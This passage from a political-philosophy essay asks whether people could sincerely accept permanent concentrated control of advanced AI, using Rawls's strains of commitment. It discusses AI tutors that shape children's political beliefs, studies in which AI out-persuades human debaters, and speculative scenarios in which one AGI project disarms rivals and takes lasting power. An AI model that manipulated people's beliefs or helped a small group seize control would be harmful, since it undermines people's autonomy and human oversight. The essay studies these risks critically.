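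A defender of Society B can use that reply to object. Nora's father found the agreement hard to keep because he remembered having a vote. If his children don't miss having one, the strain will end when he dies. Over the centuries, nearly everyone a party might represent will have been born in Society B. The agreement would then be hard on a few people at the start and easy for everyone afterwards.

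But Rawls's test requires more than an absence of complaints, because Nora has to affirm the principle that leaves her without a say. A poll that found her happy wouldn't show whether she has thought about the arrangement and considers it just, has stopped wanting what she can't have, or was taught by the controllers to be happy.

### Informed endorsement

Suppose Nora has read histories of democracy by people who admired it and has argued about it with her father for years. She knows that in Society A she would have 40 and a vote. She considers herself the controllers' equal, as a patient can consider herself her surgeon's equal. But she concludes that elected governments handled dangerous technology badly and that a small group should control it.

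Rawls observes that people sometimes doubt their moral attitudes when they learn how they acquired them, for instance in submission to authority. He thinks someone in a just society can settle this doubt, because her teachers gave her reasons as soon as she could follow them and she would have chosen the principles behind her upbringing under fair conditions. Nora could at least examine the origins of her opinion without losing it, so she can keep the agreement sincerely. If everybody in Society B came to agree in this way, it would be false that some people could not affirm the arrangement, and the argument from strain would fail.

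Nora's case alone gives the defender only limited support. Her friend reads the same books and decides that the controllers have no right to rule. People who inquire freely usually disagree like this. A party doesn't know which of the two women it represents. Nora could also change her mind at fifty, and she would then have to go on honouring an arrangement she no longer believed in and could not change.

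### Resignation

Now suppose at fifteen Nora cared a lot about a marsh near her home, where she had found a rare moth. She wrote to the controllers, who sent a polite reply and drained the marsh for a data centre. After a few more letters she lost interest, and she now says politics is for people who enjoy quarrelling.

Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, calls wants like hers adaptive preferences, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes decides they are too sour to eat. If all that matters is whether people have what they want, the fox loses nothing by going without. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion of them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

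The foreword to Elster's book adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. This is a problem for the defender, because if Nora's generation could get used to anything, it could get used to payments of 12 as well as 120, and its contentment would be no evidence that the payments had to be generous.

Adapting isn't always bad, though. A footballer who ruins his knees may come to love coaching, and nobody thinks his love of it is fake. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers on the subject would disregard such preferences altogether. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are worth acting on by how the person herself appraises them. So we might ask Nora to suppose that she stopped caring about the marsh only because caring was useless.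 She might be glad of the change, as the footballer is, or she might feel cheated.

Even if Nora is glad, she has only accepted her own life. The footballer can love coaching and still think the tackle that injured him was a foul. Likewise, Nora can enjoy her moths without thinking it is just for the controllers alone to decide what happens to marshes.

Other philosophers focus less on how a person came to want something than on what she lacks. Martha Nussbaum, whose list of capabilities includes political control, could say that Nora lacks something important whether or not she wants it. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about preferences that a person formed in bad conditions and that conflict with her flourishing. These approaches work well for a woman who eats last because she has never known anything else. Nora is healthy, educated and comfortable,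 so they give a reason to object to her situation only if lacking a say is a serious deprivation in itself, which the defender denies.

Rawls's test is hard to apply to Nora. He describes withdrawn people as cynical and left out, and she feels neither. But he also says that when people withdraw, society's principles "fail to engage our moral sensibility", and that is true of Nora, who obeys the rules without any view about whether they are just. As in a democracy, indifference like hers neither condemns the society nor counts in its favour, so the defender can't rely on it to show that people like Nora affirm the arrangement.

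### Belief that the controllers produced

In the last version of the story, AI tutors designed by the controllers have taught Nora since she was four. They are patient and funny, and she loves them. They have told her that every elected government ended in ruin and that the controllers saved the world.

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how well this might work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had done paid research and could earn bonuses. The AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

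The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

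In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) similarly reports that a single interaction changed partisans' attitudes only briefly.

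These results don't show that AI can give anyone a lasting political creed. But Nora talks to her tutors every day. If the 1.9 points that remained after each conversation added up, about 53 conversations would move someone from one end of the scale to the other. If each conversation only renewed a fading effect, a thousand of them might leave her no more than 13 points from where she started. We can't tell from the experiments which is closer to the truth, because they did not test repeated conversations on the same question. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes closer, with data on 770 Italian adults who talked to AI in four rounds, but four rounds are very different from a childhood. The British participants also went home to newspapers and relatives that could contradict the AI, while Nora might hear much less to contradict her tutors.

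People can also act in support of something they don't believe in. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A tutor might therefore get Nora to sign a petition thanking the controllers without changing what she thinks of them, and her signature would not amount to affirming the arrangement.

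The controllers might not even have to tell the tutors what to say. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that governments that control the media already influence what AI models write, because the models learn from text those media produce. One of its six studies compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that rulers who shape what people publish can influence what the tutors say without controlling them directly.

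Even if such teaching worked well, Rawls would not count the result in the agreement's favor. In section 35.2 of *Justice as Fairness*, he says that citizens must believe the general facts about their society for good reasons, and that these beliefs must not be illusions or delusions. He takes both terms from Marx. A delusion is a false or unreasonable belief that people accept because they need it to play their part and the institutions need them to hold it. If Nora can accept her place only because she believes, falsely, that elections always end in ruin, she is deluded in this sense.

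The defender can answer that somebody teaches every child. Rawls expects people in a just society to get their idea of themselves as citizens largely from its public culture, and the children of Society A will hear that they are equals long before they can question it. So we can't dismiss Nora's belief merely because people in power taught it to her. It matters more whether she could find out how and why they taught it, check it against sources they don't control, and still believe it. Tutors who said only true things but never mentioned a decent elected government would fail this standard, and some of Society A's schools might fail it too.

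Rawls relies on freedom of thought to correct such failures, because open inquiry tends to expose illusions over time. Society B has free speech, but when Nora wants to check what her tutors told her, she asks an AI that the controllers run.

### Contentment without a false belief

Suppose instead that Nora sincerely believes the controllers should rule. She thinks some people are meant to decide things and others, including her, are meant to be looked after. Nobody has misled her, and she isn't resigned.

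In section 38.3, Rawls says that the strains of commitment are excessive when we can no longer affirm the principles while "viewing ourselves as free and equal citizens". Nora no longer views herself that way, so her contentment doesn't show that a free and equal citizen could live with the arrangement.

Rawls gives the parties another reason to discount her contentment. He says their highest-order interest is in how institutions shape their other interests, including the most fundamental ones. They choose before Society B has educated anyone, so they can consider what it would do to the people they represent. If it would make a woman content by removing her sense that she is anyone's equal, they would count that against the arrangement.

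### Whether this begs the question

A believer in benevolent rule will say that Rawls has rigged the test. Many people in history have seen their king as a kind of father and felt no shame about it. If only people who consider themselves their rulers' equals may judge, rule by a few starts at a great disadvantage.

Rawls admits that he relies on this view of people. He wants the description of the original position to include every premise the argument needs, including psychological ones, so that we know which premises we have to justify. He also says that the right social minimum depends on the ideas of person and society that his theory starts from, as well as on human needs. The defender therefore can't accuse him of hiding the assumption, but she can still ask why she should accept it.

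One reason is that she seems to need it herself. She argues that people could agree to Society B because the payments make it worthwhile, and their agreement matters only if they are entitled to refuse. She could give up the idea of agreement and defend Society B as good care for people who need looking after. But then she would have to explain why the controllers don't need looking after too, when the only difference is that they gained control first.

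A further reason is that most people who would now have to decide about concentrated control already think of themselves as free and equal. Rawls takes this idea from the public culture of democracies, where he says no party normally dares to deny openly that its policies should benefit every citizen. This is a good reason for people in those democracies, but it has little force for anyone else. After three centuries, Society B would have its own public culture, and a philosopher there could use its ideas about rulers and dependants to build a theory on which Society B is just. Rawls could ask whether those ideas would survive free inquiry. If they did, it is hard to see what else he could say to that philosopher without abandoning his own method.

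### What remains without the assumption

Someone who rejects Rawls's view of people can still object to some kinds of contentment. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from the "first political question" of how to secure order, protection, safety and trust. He argues that a state that coerces people and claims they would be wrong to fight back owes each of them a justification, and that its power alone doesn't provide one. He says this demand doesn't rest on a liberal view of the person, and he thinks some non-liberal states have met it.

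He adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it is "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". This rules out what the tutors taught Nora, without assuming that she is anyone's equal. Her resignation doesn't help the controllers, because she got used to their power without accepting any justification of it. But her informed endorsement would count, and so might her belief that she is meant to be looked after, if she didn't get it from the controllers.

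Society B therefore does better by Williams's standard than by Rawls's. Williams treats harms such as pain, torture, humiliation and death as basic, and the controllers protect Nora from most of them. He also thinks that in the modern world only liberal states meet the demand, largely because people have stopped believing the stories that used to justify hierarchy. But that is a claim about history, and the defender can reply that the dangers of advanced AI provide a new justification that doesn't depend on such stories.

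The principle has its own problems. Williams concedes that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Newey explains in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams asks whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Nobody can test that on Nora. Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the principle is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from politics itself. If so, a reader who turned to Williams to avoid Rawls's moral assumption may have to accept a different one. That assumption is much smaller, though, and someone who believes the controllers are benevolent has little reason to defend their right to manufacture agreement.

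To show that Nora's contentment was her own, the controllers would have to let people outside their group run schools, publish what they liked and build AI tutors that the controllers could not alter. They could keep control of every farm, factory and data centre, but not of the AI that answers children's questions. Under concentrated control, nobody could make them give that up.

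## Does the test still count if sharing control is dangerous?

A defender of Society B can accept that Nora and her father have a real complaint and still reject Society A, because she thinks giving everyone a say in advanced AI could get most of them killed. The original description of the two societies covered income and power but not danger. If the people of Society A would probably destroy themselves within fifty years, a party would be foolish to choose it just because everyone could affirm its principles until then.

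### What the comparison requires

Rawls's argument depends on what else the parties can choose. In section 29.4 of *Justice as Fairness*, he calls it essential that his two principles are "an available and satisfactory alternative" that does not strain people too much. He accepts that people sometimes cannot avoid putting their basic freedoms at risk, but says the parties can avoid this by choosing the two principles. He concedes in his note on good faith that the original position would not be well posed if there were no option that people could honour.

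In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) limits the priority of liberty in a similar way. He claims only that the parties would prefer it to the other principles on their list, which come from the history of moral and political philosophy. He adds that conditions can be favourable enough for this priority even where the political will to establish the liberties is missing. Whether conditions are favourable depends on a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its wealth, which need not be great.

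Suppose that a shared system for controlling AI would work well, but the most powerful companies and governments refuse to join it. Conditions are still favourable by Rawls's definition, which doesn't count a lack of political will as an unfavourable condition. These companies and governments can't justify keeping control by saying there is no alternative, because only their refusal prevents one.

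The priority of liberty already rules out the economic argument for Society B. Rawls adds that this holds even when the people who lose the liberties are the ones who gain economically, as the tenant does. But he allows limits on one basic liberty to protect other basic liberties, as in his discussion of Mill's extra votes, and he counts the liberty and integrity of the person among these. A defender of Society B who argues from safety therefore has a much better claim to Rawls's support than one who argues from the 120.

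### The case for keeping control in few hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Before long, any inventive science student could have worked out the method. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the penalty, a world of eight billion would have 8,000 such people.

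He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless the world becomes much better at stopping dangerous acts. At present, the world can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing such acts, or stop governments from doing so. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

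AI could create this kind of danger even if nobody wanted to destroy anything. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to somebody willing to take more risk. He also discusses what he and his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in which even a very unwise action becomes likely when many groups can each take it alone, because only one has to misjudge the danger. Suppose each group that runs the most capable AI has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. With five groups, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5%, and with fifty it is about 40%.

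Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines. A defender of Society B could propose the same for AI. Bostrom also says that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one superpower would in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

The need for secrecy and speed strengthens the case for keeping control with a few. In the bomb story, the discoverer cannot explain to his colleagues why they should stop publishing without telling them how to make the bomb. Voters would have the same difficulty debating an AI danger if explaining it clearly also showed people how to cause it. Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if AI improves very quickly, many decisions will have to rest on the judgement of particular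 people, as in a military campaign, because regulations take too long to write.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He doesn't say whether much stronger surveillance and global government would be good overall. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage and says he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from unlikely extremes. Hanson was responding to Bostrom's paper when it first appeared, years before today's AI systems, so his point about missing data is weak evidence about AI now. His worry about extremes still applies to anyone who would permanently give up a say because of a danger that may never arise.

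### Running AI and replacing the people who run it

The safety case is a strong objection to letting everyone run their own advanced AI system, but people can have a say over such systems without running one. For example, a city can let all its residents vote for the council that hires and fires its train managers without letting any more people drive the trains, which only trained drivers operate.

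The unilateralist's curse also applies only where one group can act alone. Suppose at least three of five operators must approve any risky step. If each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving it, three or more will do so about once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in 100 for a single operator. Real operators read the same reports and tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be much smaller, but sharing a decision can still make it safer. Bostrom similarly suggests a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission.

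His argument also supports a narrower power than the controllers have, namely the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as mass murder, and to prevent disasters between states. Someone could have that power without deciding what AI tutors teach, which marshes to drain or how much to pay the tenant.

Rawls distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. A meeting needs rules about who speaks when, because not everyone can speak at once, but a rule against defending certain doctrines restricts freedom of speech. Licensing a few operators regulates the citizens' share in control, much as rules about taking turns regulate speech, whereas Society B takes that share away.

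A defender could reply that even the power to replace the operators is dangerous. Voters might elect someone reckless, or an enemy might attack during a handover. A constitution could reduce both risks by replacing operators a few at a time and making safety rules slow to change. Secrecy is harder to deal with. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman, as vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. Americans could vote in those years, but they couldn't take the project into account because their government kept it from them. If AI has to be that secret, citizens will have to rely on representatives who are allowed to know more, and they will have less control than their right to vote suggests.

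### The danger of one group

Having few operators does not by itself make Society B safe. Bostrom warns that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to govern. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests, speculatively by its own account, that the first project to build superintelligent AI might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and keep rivals from building the same thing. The project might then choose to hand power back, but no one else could make that choice for it.

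The defender therefore has to count the risk from the controllers as well as the risk from accidents and misuse by outsiders. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose shared control carries a 3% chance of catastrophe over a century, and concentrated control reduces the risk from accidents and outsiders to 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the controllers turn murderous or make a fatal mistake that nobody can stop, Society B is about twice as dangerous as Society A, but it is safer if that chance is 1%.

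Several proposals try to limit both risks. One is open global investment, the model in Bostrom's 2025 paper, in which companies developing AGI would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. The host country's government would set safety rules and could halt development. Bostrom says the present situation already roughly approximates the model, and he adds in a preamble that he offers it for comparison and not out of strong conviction.

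He compares models by their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. By the same formula, control of AI in Society B scores about 0.9999999.

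Owning shares does not guarantee much of a say, however. In one version, Bostrom gives some shares one vote and others 1,000. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each, their owners would cast 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely held too. He also concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, although governments or charities could buy shares for them. A man with an income of 40 and no savings would depend mostly on his government, and would have much more influence if he lived in the host country. The model would come closer to Society A if everyone received a voting share they could not sell.

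Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which many countries shared ownership of communications satellites. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, which would keep the number of operators low. It would also make the leading country less likely to become a dictatorship and, where possible, avoid locking in major decisions.

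Bostrom doubts that powerful countries would agree to an international project, and expects it to be slow and hard to protect from spies if it hired staff from nearly 200 countries. He thinks we should compare his model with other realistic plans. That is sensible advice for a government deciding what to do this year, but the parties in the original position need to know whether a society that wanted to share control could do so safely.

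### If shared control is tolerably safe

Suppose a few licensed operators, whom the public can replace, run advanced AI about as safely as airlines now fly passengers. Society A is then an available and satisfactory alternative, so the test applies fully. If some people could not sincerely affirm their permanent exclusion throughout their lives, and everyone could affirm shared control, the parties must refuse Society B.

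The defender may answer that concentrated control is still slightly safer. If the risk of human extinction over a century is 2% in Society A and 1% in Society B, the difference amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That is a large loss to accept for equal standing, and a utilitarian would probably reject it. Rawls's test requires only an option that people can honour, not the safest one, and he gives no level of risk at which an alternative stops being satisfactory. People do accept some danger for the sake of liberty, for example when they forbid the police to search homes at will. They would not accept unlimited danger, but we cannot use the test to decide how much is too much.

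### If shared control is unsafe for a time

Shared control might be too dangerous now but safe in twenty years, once engineers have learned to inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties and to block their worst uses. Bostrom allows for this, saying that vulnerabilities can close as protective technology arrives. For such periods, Rawls permits limits on basic liberties only where a society cannot yet establish those liberties effectively, and only as far as the limits help to prepare for a time when they are no longer needed (*A Theory of Justice*, section 26).

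In section 39 Rawls partly supports the defender. He says that unequal political liberty might have been a permissible adjustment to the conditions of the eighteenth century, but that slavery and religious intolerance were not. His most extreme example is of city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. He thinks this could be defensible as an improvement, because citizens of every city run the same risk of capture, the slavery is not hereditary and the masters are not too severe. He expects the cities to abandon it eventually and exchange prisoners. But he says none of this tends to justify hereditary slavery.

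The tenant is far better off than those captives, but the same reasoning applies to him. If the alternative were probably death, he could affirm a principle such as "a few people may control AI until the rest of us can safely share it, and no longer". Under that principle he still has a claim to a say, though he has agreed to postpone it. Society B asks him to give up his claim altogether, and Nora's too.

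The promise is sincere only if the control is actually temporary. If the controllers decide when the danger has passed, they can always find another danger. Their authority could instead lapse every five years unless an elected assembly renewed it. The controllers would also have to spend those years making shared control safer, and control only the systems that create the danger, which would not include most AI tutors. They also could not use the time to train people to want no other arrangement. Rawls says that even where we may act for other people's good, the prospect of their later consent does not license "assaults on one's convictions and character".

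A written end date may not be enough. Roman dictators took office for at most six months, until Sulla held the post without a limit and Julius Caesar received it for life. Someone outside the group therefore needs the means to make the controllers leave. Bostrom mentions one possibility, a mechanism that would let several parties acting together disable critical AI hardware remotely. Those parties could stop the controllers without being able to run the systems themselves. If even that were too dangerous, there would be no safe way to share control during those years, and the test could not be used to recommend anything until there was one.

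### If no safe form of shared control exists

Suppose that every way of sharing control, including the power to replace a few operators, would sooner or later kill most people, and that this will never change. Nobody could honour an agreement that was going to destroy them, and some people could not honour Society B either. This is the situation in Rawls's note. The parties cannot agree to anything in good faith, so the test doesn't count for or against concentrated control.

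Society B still has not passed the test. The defender can argue that concentrated control is necessary for survival, and most people would probably prefer it to dying, but she can no longer claim that free and equal people would agree to it as just. Rawls calls enslaving captives "less unjust" than killing them, which does not mean it is just. The tenant might obey the controllers only because he needs them to survive, and keep looking for an alternative.

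It would also be hard for her to show that this is our situation. Even if she found faults in Bostrom's shareholding plan or Forethought's joint project, there may be better designs. She would have to rule out doing without the most dangerous AI, too. Bostrom thinks halting all technological research is hopeless, but that giving up especially dangerous lines of research can make sense. Citizens could share control over a ban even if they could not safely share control over the technology, as long as inspectors could detect violations. Bostrom leaves open even the weaker claim that the world is vulnerable to some future invention.

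### Strains under shared control

Society A makes demands on people too. A woman who spent twenty years building an AI company would have to let the public overrule and perhaps dismiss her. She may be bitter, and may be right that most voters understand the systems much less well than she does. But her complaint is like that of the man who longs to be king, since she keeps her liberties and a vote and can try to persuade people.

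Keeping the agreement would be harder for people who are outvoted on a grave risk. Suppose 60% of citizens vote to launch an AI system that might cure many diseases but has, according to its own engineers, a 2% chance of killing hundreds of millions of people. A father who voted against it would have to accept the decision as just. People who lose an ordinary vote can hope to win the next one, but that is little comfort if the decision is irreversible. Rawls's reply to Howe and Roemer, that people whose fundamental interests are secure have no wish to leave, would not apply to this father, because his would not be secure. Simple majority rule over advanced AI might therefore fail the same test as Society B.

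Society A could require 80% of voters to approve any step that might be catastrophic and irreversible. Rawls accepts limits on majority rule if they narrow everyone's political liberty equally and make liberty as a whole more secure. But a little over 20% of voters could then block the system, and a mother whose child has one of the diseases would have to accept that. The citizens can vote again next year, but her child may not live that long. I think the father has the stronger complaint, because the launch would put his family in danger against his will, while the veto would deny the mother a benefit she never had. Still, we could hardly expect that argument to persuade her.

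People in Society B would face the same strains, since the controllers could also launch the system or withhold it. The Brown University experiment suggested that having a vote may not reconcile the losers to the result. But the father in Society A could demand to see the engineers' estimate, ask a court to enforce the 80% rule and campaign for a higher threshold. In Society B, the controllers might never tell him there was a risk.
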